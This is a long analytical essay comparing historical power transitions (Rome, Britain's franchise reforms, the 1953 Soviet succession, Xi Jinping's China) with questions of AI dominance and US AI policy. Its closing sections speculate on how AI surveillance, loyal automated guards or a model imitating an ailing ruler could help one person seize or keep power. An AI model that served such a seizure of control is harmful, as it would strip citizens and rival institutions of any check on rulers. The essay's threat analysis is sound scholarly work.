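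Caesar won the war and became dictator for life, and a group of senators killed him in March 44 BC. They seem to have expected the Republic to resume. Instead, Caesar's eighteen-year-old heir, Octavian, used Caesar's money and name to raise a private army of veterans, and the next year he marched on Rome and made himself consul. After twelve more years of intermittent war, he defeated his last rival, Mark Antony, at Actium in 31 BC.

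In January 27 BC Octavian announced that he was handing the state back to the Senate and people. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and a ten-year command, later renewed, over the provinces where most of the legions stood. Citizens still elected consuls. In AD 6 he set up a treasury to pay soldiers a bonus on discharge, so they depended on the emperor instead of the general who had led them. Soldiers' dependence on their generals had started the civil wars. His successor, Tiberius, moved the elections to the Senate in AD 14, and the historian Tacitus reports that the people only grumbled. The last part of the change was gradual, but it came after an army had settled who ruled.

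### Whether the Republic had to fall

The usual explanation for the Republic's fall combines the wealth of conquest with the new kind of soldier. According to *The Historiography of the Late Roman Republic*, the professional army "alienated the legions from the state". The Oxford historian P. A. Brunt gave the fullest social account, in a 1962 essay and in *The Fall of the Roman Republic* (1988). He argued that most legionaries came from the rural poor and wanted land. A Senate of landowners would not provide it, and was equally slow to satisfy Rome's Italian allies and the city poor. When generals attacked the Senate, few people outside it had a reason to defend it.

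Erich Gruen disagreed in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic*, first published in 1974. According to the blog Obstinate Classicist (2013), he refused "to read the past in light of the Civil War". He denied that breakdown or moral decline explains the Republic's fall. In the decades after Sulla, the old families kept winning the consulship, courts kept trying powerful men, and assemblies passed sensible laws. The armies of the 60s and 50s BC mostly went home when their wars ended, as Pompey's did. On this reading, the war of 49 BC happened because a few men misjudged one another, and it destroyed a working republic. The vote of 370 to 22 fits Gruen's view well, since it suggests that almost the whole Senate wanted to avoid war.

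Ancient Roman History 31-14's *Marius, Sulla, Pompey and the fall of the Republic* points out that nobody knows how many Romans were landless, or whether recruiting them would have changed an army's behaviour. Most of Sulla's men in 88 BC had joined up for a war in Italy. He was the lawful consul and a mob had taken away his command, so they could think of themselves as the loyal side.

But the republic was less healthy than Gruen made it sound. Election violence left Rome without consuls at the start of 52 BC, a crowd burned down the Senate house, and the Senate made Pompey sole consul to restore order. Gruen also has to explain why a quarrel about one man's prosecution could bring down a state. Politicians often misjudge one another without starting a civil war, but Caesar could start one because his army would follow him against the government. Brunt explains the army better, while Gruen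 is probably right that the war was avoidable. If he is, elections and courts can work fairly normally until shortly before a republic ends, and outside observers who check only those institutions would get little warning.

Rome also gave the vote to more people during these years, so the contrast with Britain isn't simple. Its Italian allies rebelled in 91 BC, and Rome offered them citizenship to end the revolt. The census counted about 394,000 citizens in 115 BC and about 910,000 in 70 BC. A wider electorate didn't save the Republic, partly because citizens had to come to Rome to vote and partly because votes no longer decided who controlled the legions.

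### Britain's century and its voters

Britain's supremacy was naval and industrial. For most of the century after 1815, no rival could stop Britain at sea. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that it made nearly 23% of the world's manufactured goods in 1880. But it could not have conquered Germany or Russia, so it never had a decisive strategic advantage.

Parliament widened the vote three times in the nineteenth century. The Reform Act of 1832 took seats from "rotten boroughs", places with hardly any voters, and gave them to the growing industrial cities. In towns, it also gave the vote to men whose homes were worth at least £10 a year in rent. The 1867 Act added most male householders in towns, including many workers, and the 1884 Act did the same for the countryside. In 1918 the vote went to nearly all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a property test. Women got it on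 the same terms as men in 1928.

| Law | Share of adult men who could vote | Share of all adults who could vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 18% (England and Wales) | under 10% |
| 1867 | about 33% | about 16% |
| 1884 | about 60% (in 1908) | just under 30% |
| 1918 | 95% (England and Wales, 1921) | about 75% |
| 1928 | over 99% (England and Wales, 1931) | 99% |

The figures come from different sources, so small differences between rows mean little. The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* gives the 18%, and The Politics Teacher's *The history of voting rights* gives the shares of all adults after 1832 and 1867. UK Parliament's *Influence and indifference* gives the 60%, which works out to just under 30% of all adults. The last two rows are calculated from the numbers of electors and people in A Vision of Britain's *1931 Census of England and Wales, General Report, Table 23*. The 75% is an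 estimate, because the table for 1921 leaves out women between 21 and 30.

Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, calculates that at most 16.6% of the United Kingdom's adult men could vote in 1847, and probably nearer 15%, since some men were registered in two places. The maximum varied widely by place. It was about one in five in England and one in thirteen in Ireland, but one in fifty in County Mayo and over half in the Yorkshire town of Beverley. Spychal says this system was not a democracy.

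Britain's dominance did not stop it from becoming a democracy, but it is hard to find evidence that dominance helped. When Britain's lead over other powers was greatest, two thirds of British men and all British women could not vote. By the time women could vote on equal terms with men, the United States had overtaken Britain economically and won the right to an equal navy. Sweden and France widened the vote in the same period, though neither was a dominant power.

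### Why Parliament gave the vote away

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites who controlled parliaments gave the vote to people who might tax them because they feared revolution and nothing less would prevent it. A frightened elite can promise to tax itself more and pay the poor. But revolts are hard to organise, and the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote is more believable because it lets them set taxes themselves in later years.

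Their model makes this precise, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the poor make up 90% of the population and earn 10 a year each, while the average income, including the rich, is 20. The government can't tax above 40%, because people would then move their work out of its reach. A 40% tax shared out equally pays everyone 8 and costs a poor person 4, leaving them with 14. If the poor revolt instead, they seize everything but destroy almost half of it, and each poor person gets 12 a year permanently.

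With the vote, the poor choose the 40% tax every year, get 14, and have no reason to revolt. Without it, the elite pays the tax only in years when a revolt is possible. Let *q* be the chance that a revolt is possible in any given year, and let *β*, say 0.95, be the weight people give next year's income compared with this year's. In a year when a revolt is possible, the elite's best promise is worth the equivalent of 14 − 4*β*(1 − *q*) a year. If *q* is 0.1, that is about 10.6, which is less than 12, so the elite must give the poor the vote or face a revolt. If *q* is 0.8, it is about 13.2, which is enough to prevent a revolt.

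In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a constant threat of revolution makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because the poor can rely on payments that the elite will always be too scared to stop. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck long before full parliamentary democracy.

The evidence that the threat of revolution led to reform in Britain is fairly good for 1832. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck tested the idea with the Swing riots, a rising of farm labourers that spread from Kent in August 1830. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. In the election of 1831, which was in effect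 a vote on reform, constituencies near more riots swung further towards the reformers. Their most cautious estimate is that the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains. The riots don't predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, so it is less likely that the rioting districts already favoured reform.

The threat of revolution was also real in 1866, when crowds rioted in Hyde Park a year before the Second Reform Act. Some historians prefer to explain that Act by party competition. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the House of Commons for Lord Derby's Conservative minority government, got a more radical bill passed than the Liberal one he had just helped defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the new voters were mostly in towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and that the party lost the next election. Disraeli may simply have miscalculated. Acemoglu and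 Robinson don't claim that fear of revolution won women the vote, which they attribute mainly to changing social values.

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico 2004) offers a rival account in which the elite widens the vote because it benefits, without being forced. When a seat has a hundred voters, a politician can win it with jobs and favours for the few who might change sides. With ten thousand voters, each voter's share of the favours is too small to matter, and a politician does better by promising clean water or paved roads. Voters who were never going to get the favours, often most of the existing electorate, therefore have a reason to extend the vote. This is close to selectorate theory, except that members of the ruling group ask for a larger coalition.

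Lizzeri and Persico's evidence is what the government did after the 1832 reform. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in the big provincial cities was only 29. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the money went on sewers, water and roads. Payments to the poor fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to under 1% for most of the rest of the century, the opposite of what we would expect after 1832 if the threat theory were right. Acemoglu and Robinson can point to the later rise in taxes, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of unrest played some part and say both explanations can be true.

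It matters a good deal whether elites widen the vote because they fear revolt or because they want better government. If the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could never revolt, the elite would pay them nothing and never widen the vote. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, but France's assembly took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, and the elected president, Louis Napoleon, seized full power in a coup the next year. An elite that felt safe would have less to lose by doing the same. In Lizzeri and Persico's account, such an elite might still keep elections because they give it better government. The correlation between riots and votes in 1831 makes it hard to believe that reform was purely voluntary, but cholera gave the rich a reason to want competent government even without riots.

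### Ruling without consent abroad

Hardly any of this applied to the empire. Settlers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand got their own parliaments, but India, with about 294 million people in 1901, had a British viceroy and around a thousand senior officials, most of them British. Indian taxpayers paid for a large army that Britain also used in Africa and China, so the government did not have to ask British voters for the money.

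British voters were not a reliable check either. On 13 April 1919, four months after the first general election in which women could vote, soldiers under General Reginald Dyer fired on an unarmed crowd in Amritsar, killing 379 people by the official count. The House of Commons supported his removal from command, but the House of Lords voted in his favour, and newspaper readers raised £26,000 for him. A 1919 law gave about five million Indians a vote for provincial councils, while British officials kept control of the army and the police.

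In the 1950s, more than twenty years after all British adults had gained the vote, the colonial government in Kenya hanged more than a thousand people and detained tens of thousands during the Mau Mau rising. In 2013 Britain acknowledged that its officials had tortured detainees and agreed to pay about £20 million to some 5,000 of them. So a state can become more democratic at home while it rules other people by force. Even if democracy survived in the dominant state, it would give the rest of the world little protection.

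Britain did sometimes bring coercive methods home. Robert Peel set up an organised police force in the Irish counties in 1814 and another in London in 1829. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh 2023) describes how the English gentry had resisted professional police for over a century because they thought a force under the king's control would lead to absolute monarchy. Many accepted professional police in the 1830s, after Parliament had taken control of the king's civil spending in 1831 and reduced his influence over elections with the Reform Act of 1832. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 required towns to elect councils and set up police forces under them. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, the police took 23% of the next year's spending. The paper interprets the Reform Act mainly as a restraint on the executive, which is another alternative to the theory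 that fear of revolution drove reform. On this reading, propertied voters also refused the government professional police until they controlled its budget.

### Whom the soldiers obeyed

Parliament had controlled the army in a similar way since 1689. Each year it approved the military budget and passed the law that officers needed to enforce discipline. Until 1871 most officers bought their ranks, so they came from the same propertied families as members of Parliament. The state paid the pensions of discharged soldiers who qualified for them. A British general had no land to give his men and was unlikely to command the same army for nine years.

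The closest British equivalent of Pompey was the Duke of Wellington, who had beaten Napoleon at Waterloo. He became prime minister and opposed parliamentary reform. In May 1832, when Grey resigned because the king would not help him get the reform bill through the Lords, the king turned to Wellington. Reformers called on people to refuse taxes and withdraw their savings in gold, and worried savers took more than a million pounds out of the Bank of England. Wellington could not find enough politicians willing to join a government. He gave up within a week or so, and Grey's bill became law in June. Nothing suggests that Wellington considered using troops to stay in office, and a government that needed lenders, taxpayers and a majority in the Commons could not have lasted long by force.

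Part of the difference was geography. The East India Company, a private firm, had more than 200,000 soldiers in India by the 1850s, several times the number of British troops stationed at home. Caesar's legions could walk to Rome, but the Company's soldiers would have needed the navy to carry them to London. British officers did once put pressure on a government, though they threatened to leave the army, not to march on the capital as Sulla's men had. In March 1914, nearly sixty officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than impose Irish self-government on Ulster. The government promised not to make them do it, then took the promise back, and the war secretary resigned.

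Rome's rulers also needed the cooperation of far fewer people than Britain's did. Augustus governed perhaps 50 million people with about 300,000 soldiers, whom he paid with taxes from the provinces. British governments depended on taxes from the British public, and in 1916 they began to conscript British men. Many soldiers had no vote, and by 1918 few politicians were willing to defend that, although historians disagree about how often mass armies lead to democracy. A ruler with personally loyal AI systems could manage with even fewer people than Augustus did.

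Britain is therefore less reassuring than its record of reform suggests. Its rulers shared power in 1832 and 1918, when they badly needed the cooperation of people who could refuse it. Cases where they shared power without that need are harder to find. The best candidate involves voters who wanted public works such as drains more than personal favours, but those people could already vote.

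## Succession without elections in the Soviet Union in 1953 and in China today

Rome under the emperors had no settled way to choose a new ruler. When officers of the guard murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, the Senate discussed restoring the Republic, but other guardsmen found his uncle Claudius in the palace and proclaimed him emperor. A democracy avoids this by holding elections on dates known in advance. Without competitive elections, the people who control the soldiers and the most powerful technology have a large say in who rules next.

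In 1953 Lavrentiy Beria controlled both the Soviet secret police and the atomic programme, but he lost the struggle to succeed Stalin. Xi Jinping, who is 73, has removed the limit on his own term as China's president and named no heir, while China competes with the United States for the lead in AI. Neither state counts as dominant. But if a democracy gained AI dominance and later stopped holding real elections, it would also have to settle succession without them, and fewer people could influence the outcome.

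### Why an heir is dangerous and so is having none

A ruler who names a successor gives that person a motive to remove him early and the standing to do it. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the crown-prince problem, a term they take from the political scientist John Herz. If a ruler names nobody, the supporters he keeps loyal with money, posts or protection begin to wonder, as he ages, who will provide these when he is gone. If they can't agree on a successor, each has to prepare for a fight. The losers often end up in prison or dead, so somebody may strike first. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem.

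In 1969 the Chinese Communist Party wrote Lin Biao, the defence minister, into its constitution as Mao Zedong's successor. By 1971 Mao had turned against him, and Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia while fleeing after what the party called a failed coup. Mao's last choice, Hua Guofeng, took over after Mao died in September 1976. Hua arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies within a month, but lost most of his power to Deng Xiaoping over the next two years.

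A ruler can also try to hand over power while he is still alive. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, describe how Nursultan Nazarbayev tried this in Kazakhstan. In 2019, after 29 years in power, he gave the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him off the council and arrested the intelligence chief, an ally of Nazarbayev.

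Naming an heir also shows the other contenders that they have lost. *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) gives the example of Robert Mugabe, whose choice of his wife left her rivals in Zimbabwe with a coup as their only way to power. Mexico's ruling party handled this better. From 1934 to 2000, each president picked his successor from the cabinet as late as he could, and kept three or four ministers hoping until then. Power changed hands peacefully eleven times. But Mexican presidents had to leave after six years, so everyone knew when the job would fall vacant.

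### Moscow, March to June 1953

Joseph Stalin had a stroke on 1 March 1953, and his guards, afraid of disturbing him, did not enter his room until late that evening. He died on 5 March. He had named no heir and had recently damaged the obvious candidates. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) treats the successions to Stalin and Mao as a settling of scores more than a competition between visions of the future, and Stalin had created new grievances shortly before his death. The book's sample chapter opens in October 1952, when he attacked Vyacheslav Molotov in front of the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally chose the party's leaders. The party had seen Molotov as Stalin's deputy. Stalin also proposed a new leadership of younger men.

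On the evening of Stalin's death, his lieutenants shared out the top posts. Georgy Malenkov became head of the government, Molotov took foreign affairs, Nikolai Bulganin took defence and Nikita Khrushchev ran the party's central office. Lavrenty Beria became Malenkov's first deputy and head of an interior ministry that now included the secret police. He had also run the atomic project since August 1945 as chairman of its Special Committee, which was nominally part of the government but, according to the Wilson Center, answered directly to Stalin in practice.

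McColgan notes in *Stalin is Dead! Examining the Post-Stalin Succession Crisis* that Beria looked like the most likely successor in the first months after Stalin's death. He unexpectedly led the reforms. The government released more than a million prisoners, and Beria's ministry announced that a supposed plot by Kremlin doctors, which Stalin had been using to start a new terror, had been invented.

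Beria's colleagues had known him for fifteen years as the head of the police, and they did not trust him as a reformer. Khrushchev sounded them out one by one. He had to win over Malenkov, who had been Beria's ally, and Bulganin, who could bring in the army. The Kremlin's guards belonged to Beria's ministry, so the plotters could not use them. On 26 June Bulganin's car took a group of armed officers through the gates. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the war, joined them, and they arrested Beria during a meeting of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee. They held him in the building until after dark, then drove him out past his own men. Army units moved into the city. A secret court sentenced him to death in December, and an officer shot him the same day.

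A CIA study of the affair mentions a party document that accused Beria of moving two divisions of his ministry's troops into Moscow for a coup, which the army then countered. The accusation suited the rivals who defeated him, and if he had been about to seize power, he probably would not have walked into a meeting with them unprepared.

### Why the atomic programme did not give him the state

The Soviet atomic bomb could not protect Beria from arrest at a meeting in the Kremlin, just as the American bomb could not help Truman keep control of the steel mills he had seized. No account suggests that Beria tried to use the nuclear programme as a threat. But he could have expected it to make him indispensable, since he had run it for almost eight years and the Soviet Union was about to test its first hydrogen bomb.

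Beria turned out to be easy to replace. On the day of his arrest the Presidium abolished the Special Committee. According to *Thermonuclear summer of 53*, an article on the Russian military website Military Review, the government put the atomic directorates into a new ministry that same day. Boris Vannikov and Avraamy Zavenyagin, who had managed the project under Beria, became deputy ministers. The test went ahead on 12 August, less than seven weeks later. Thousands of scientists, engineers and factory managers had worked for Beria on the state's orders, and they kept working when the state put someone else in charge.

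The nuclear programme may even have hurt Beria, because its secrecy frightened the other leaders, who knew little about what he controlled. At a Central Committee meeting on 2 July, Malenkov accused him of deciding to explode a hydrogen bomb without the knowledge of the party or the government. By August Malenkov was boasting of the same bomb. Khrushchev had his first full briefing on nuclear weapons only in September, according to PBS, and said that he could not sleep for several days afterwards.

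The secret police were a more useful weapon at home, but Beria did not yet fully control them. The CIA study found that he began filling the ministry with his followers soon after he took it back in March, but could not do it all at once. The effort also made him enemies. In a speech included in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Beria is Condemned*, the party official Nikolai Shatalin complained that Beria appointed and removed people without the Central Committee's permission. Shatalin was speaking at a meeting called to condemn Beria, who could not answer. The speeches made there are therefore poor evidence of Beria's plans, but better evidence of what worried the speakers.

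The army decided Beria's fate. It had its own commanders and its own troops in and around Moscow, and its officers remembered that the secret police had shot thousands of their colleagues in the 1930s. To survive, Beria needed thousands of policemen to fight the army for him at a few hours' notice, but his arrest cut him off from them before he could ask.

### The leaders after Beria

For less than two years, the Soviet Union had a shared leadership in which Malenkov ran the government and Khrushchev the party. In February 1955 Khrushchev read out a decision that Malenkov lacked the knowledge and experience to head the government. The Wilson Center's *Malenkov, Georgii Maksimilianovich* lists closeness to Beria among the charges against him, though Malenkov had helped to arrest Beria.

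In June 1957 most of the Presidium voted to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do so, and Zhukov supplied military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed him. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov as well. The rivals fell "in dizzying succession", according to the overview in the Wilson Center's bulletin. Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him in 1964. None of the later losers was killed for losing, and Malenkov ended up managing a power station in Kazakhstan.

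Soviet leaders used nuclear policy against each other in these fights. In March 1954 Malenkov said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation, and Khrushchev and Molotov attacked him for defeatism. After Malenkov lost power, Khrushchev moved towards much the same view. The leaders also used policy on East Germany in this way. The University of Maryland's *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria’s Views* records Malenkov denouncing Beria for wanting to change that policy too much, while admitting that about 500,000 people had fled East Germany in two years and that the leaders had all agreed the policy was wrong. So states without elections also have policy reversals, and other governments find them harder to predict because they don't know who is winning the power struggle.

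### What usually follows a dictator's death

Most successions are quieter. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), a summary by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz of their own research, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime, meaning the ruling group and its rules, was still in power one year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Coups occurred in the year of the leader's death in only 6% of cases, compared with 32% for other exits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that the people left behind had chosen to support the old leader and would risk their own privileges by fighting over his place.

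The comparison probably understates how disruptive a dictator's natural death is. A dictator who dies naturally in office was never overthrown, so his regime was likely sturdier to begin with. The measure also misses infighting within regimes that survive. The Soviet regime counts as having survived Stalin's death, although his successors shot one of their own and spent the next four years removing one another from power.

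Strong institutions help a dictatorship survive its leader's death. When a dictator died in office, 22% of highly personalised regimes collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or a similar body to manage the succession. After a collapse, a new dictatorship followed 70% of the time.

*After Putin*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, uses data on 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among leaders who had held power for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, protests removed 24% and coups removed 10%. Democracy followed within a year for 24% of them, compared with 48% of leaders who had ruled for less than twenty years. Of these long-ruling leaders, those who had also concentrated power in their own hands and were at least 65 when they left were followed by democracy in only 8% of cases. That group is small, so the 8% probably represents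 one or two people.

Better rules of succession may make a difference. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs from 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and counted how many were deposed by their own subjects, including those murdered or killed in civil war. They compared three ways of choosing the next king. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited. Under agnatic seniority, the throne went to the king's brothers before his sons. In elective monarchies, the nobles chose, usually from one family.

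| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Kokkonen and Sundell attribute the greater safety of kings under primogeniture mainly to the age gap between king and heir. A son of twenty can wait for a father of forty-five to die, but a brother of forty may never inherit if he waits. Kings may have adopted primogeniture because they were already secure, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself at other times. The risk of deposition was still about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election.

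Modern dictators rarely write down succession rules, and the evidence about those who do is disputed. *Countering Coups* (2017), by Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein, finds that dictators with formal succession rules face fewer coup attempts, because ambitious officials have something to gain by waiting. Its statistical method is meant to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the kind of dictator who adopts them. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) argues that written constitutional rules help the old leader leave and the new one take office peacefully. An earlier version found that having a ruling party did little on its own to predict a peaceful succession.

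Sharman thinks this research may have cause and effect the wrong way round. Using 2,400 yearly observations from 103 countries, he estimated how likely a coup was in each year, then checked which autocracies had a vice-president. Those in greater danger of a coup were less likely to have a vice-president. If only secure rulers can safely name an heir, autocracies with heirs would have fewer coups even if the heirs did nothing to prevent them. Frantz and Stein tried to deal with this problem, so their result is still some evidence, but good natural experiments are hard to find because rulers choose their own rules.

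### Xi Jinping without an heir

For about two decades before Xi Jinping took over, the Chinese Communist Party seemed to have found a way to hand on power. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping's generation put Hu Jintao, then 49, on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the party, so that he could succeed Jiang Zemin ten years later. Xi joined the committee in 2007 at 54 and succeeded Hu in 2012. An heir had years to prepare, and retired leaders were still around to restrain him. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, a study of a global sample of autocracies by Junyan Jiang, Tianyang Xi and Haojun Xie, argues that an ageing leader's efforts to arrange his succession create an important but temporary check on the next leader. Jiang Zemin died in November 2022, a month after two men led Hu Jintao out of the closing session of the party congress in front of the cameras. State media said that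 Hu was unwell.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted 2,958 to two to abolish the president's limit of two five-year terms. The presidency is the least important of Xi's three main posts. The other two, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, never had a formal limit, and officials defended the change as a way to make the rules for all three consistent. But the old limit had let people predict roughly when the next leader would take over. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, twelve of thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009 then ruled for at least another decade, died in office, or both.

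At the 2022 congress Xi kept the party leadership at 69, past the age at which his colleagues usually retired. The youngest member of the new Standing Committee, Ding Xuexiang, was already 60 and had never governed a province. If Xi died now, the state constitution would make the vice-president, Han Zheng, president, but Han has not been in the Politburo since 2022. The party has no rule for who takes over as general secretary. The Central Committee elects one, but in practice a handful of people would have to agree on the choice first.

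Xi has also removed most of the men who commanded his army. The 2022 congress put six generals on the Central Military Commission, which he chairs.

- Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him in 2024.
- Miao Hua, who oversaw political loyalty and promotions, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman, were among nine generals whose expulsion the defence ministry announced in October 2025.
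- Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff, came under investigation in January 2026.

This left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the general in charge of discipline. Most of the others were officially accused of corruption, which is common enough in the Chinese army to make the charges plausible. But Xi had promoted most of these men himself, and Zhang Youxia's father had served with Xi's in the civil war. The purges could mean that Xi is strong enough to dismiss anybody, that he can't trust even the people he picks, or both. China currently has no general like Zhukov, with enough prestige to settle a dispute among the civilian leaders.

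The party will choose its next leadership at its 21st congress, due in the autumn of 2027, when Xi will be 74. Provincial parties usually change their own leaders in the year before, which could give a future heir the regional experience that Ding lacks. The clearest sign of an heir would be the appointment of a civilian vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Hu got that post in 1999, three years before he took over, and Xi got it in 2010. When a vice-chairmanship came free in October 2025, Xi gave it to a general, Zhang Shengmin. *Last Step to the Throne*, a mathematical model of rulers and their successors, suggests why Xi might put off naming a civilian. In the model, conflict is most likely in the middle of the relationship, when the heir has become powerful and the ruler still has enough time left to replace him.

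### Who controls Chinese AI

No Chinese body resembles Beria's Special Committee. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot build the leading models. Much of the computing power belongs to Alibaba and other large internet firms, and much of the rest to three state-owned telephone companies. Huawei, which calls itself employee-owned, designs the most important Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, whose shareholders include state funds, manufactures many of them.

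The party has several ways to direct these firms. The Cyberspace Administration, which is also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, must approve AI services before the public can use them. Since 2023 its rules have required the services' output to reflect "core socialist values". Ding Xuexiang heads a party commission on science and technology. A state fund owns 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and chooses one of its three directors. Party rules call for a party branch in any company with at least three party members, and a 2017 law requires companies to help the intelligence services.

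Formal powers matter less than the party's ability to punish. In November 2020 Ant Group, a payments company, was preparing for the largest share sale in history. Regulators stopped it two days before trading was due to begin, and no Chinese court was going to overrule them. Ten days earlier Jack Ma, who had founded Ant and Alibaba, had criticised the regulators in a speech.

Xi Jinping can probably get what he wants from any AI company, but no single official below him can. The cyberspace regulator, the industry and planning ministries, the security services, the army and the provinces each hold part of the power over these companies, and Xi coordinates them by chairing the commissions. This protects him from a subordinate as powerful as Beria was, but if he died, nobody would be in charge of all these bodies.

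### What AI could change

No ruler has yet used AI to keep power into extreme old age or to win a succession, so what follows is inference from the earlier cases.

An ageing ruler loses his hold when his supporters stop believing that he can reward them later. AI systems that watched officials and commanded the police would not need such rewards, so he could depend on them for longer. He would still die eventually, even if medicine extended his life. (In September 2025 an open microphone caught Xi telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century.) Before that he might become too ill to govern, and a model trained on his speeches and past decisions could go on issuing orders in his style. In 1953 Stalin's guards hesitated for hours before entering the room where he lay ill. With such a model, a faction of the leader's staff might govern in his name for years while he appeared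 to remain in power.

AI could also make an orderly succession easier. A ruler might set the system to obey his chosen heir, but only after his death. The heir would have nothing to seize early, which would reduce the crown-prince problem, and everybody else would know whom to back. This would work only if the ruler couldn't secretly change his choice. Kokkonen and Sundell point out that kings who appointed their heirs often did so late and then switched, which left it unclear who the rightful successor was. Someone would also have to confirm the death, and others would have reason to bribe that person.

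The more worrying possibility is that someone in Beria's position would have AI. With it, Beria might have learned from surveillance of Khrushchev's conversations that his colleagues were meeting in 1953. Loyal automated guards would have searched Bulganin's car and stopped the officers inside from entering the Kremlin. Replacing the ministry's staff might have taken an afternoon instead of months. If the systems could maintain themselves, he would not have needed the scientists' goodwill either. Beria's committee had answered only to Stalin, so after Stalin died it answered in practice to Beria, its chairman, until his colleagues acted against him. If an AI programme answers only to the head of state, then when he dies it would pass in the same way to whoever runs it from day to day, and that person's rivals might have hours to react instead of the sixteen weeks they had in 1953.

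There are reasons to doubt this. Beria had informers and hidden microphones, and they did not save him. Rivals who saw one man gathering control of AI would have a strong reason to act before he finished. A careful ruler would also divide the systems among agencies that dislike one another, as Soviet leaders did with the army and the police. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will escape the control of authoritarian governments as much as democratic ones. This is a legal argument without evidence about any particular government, but if it is right, the man who seized the system might not control it for long.

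AI dominance would remove another restraint on rivals for power. When Stalin's lieutenants announced their new government in March 1953, they said that it had to prevent "disorder and panic". They feared in part that the United States would take advantage of a struggle in Moscow, and this fear gave them a reason to settle quickly. The rulers of an AI-dominant state would have no foreign enemy able to exploit their quarrels, and so less reason to compromise.

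## American AI policy through changes of power, 2023 to 2026

In the Soviet Union and China, policy has tended to change when one faction beat another in private. In the United States, which leads in AI without dominating it, some of these changes come through public elections. Voters replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one in November 2024 and gave Congress to the Democrats in November 2026. Federal AI policy changed direction after the first of these elections, as the winner had promised. It also changed direction several times under one president, which is harder to reconcile with the expectation that a leading state will use its lead steadily.

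Much of this policy took the form of executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. An order can tell agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them, but it cannot create new law, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

### The order of October 2023

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strictest part applied to any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which probably no model had used by then. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government question firms about industries the military may need. Critics thought he was stretching the law. In September 2024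 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, when he revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed a replacement, which appears in the notes of CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In it he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed his advisers to find everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of that policy.

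The change of administration undid only part of Biden's AI policy. Biden had set the agencies more than a hundred tasks, most due within a year, so they had already finished most of the work. In April 2025 the White House budget office rewrote Biden's rules on how the government uses AI, but agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to assess the risks before using AI for decisions that seriously affect people.

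### Limits on chips for most of the world

American limits on selling AI chips to China date from October 2022. In the last week of his presidency, Biden extended limits to most of the world. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 15 January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and some twenty others could buy practically none. Every other country, including India, Poland, Israel and Switzerland, was limited to roughly 50,000 leading chips up to 2027. A country in this group could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington.

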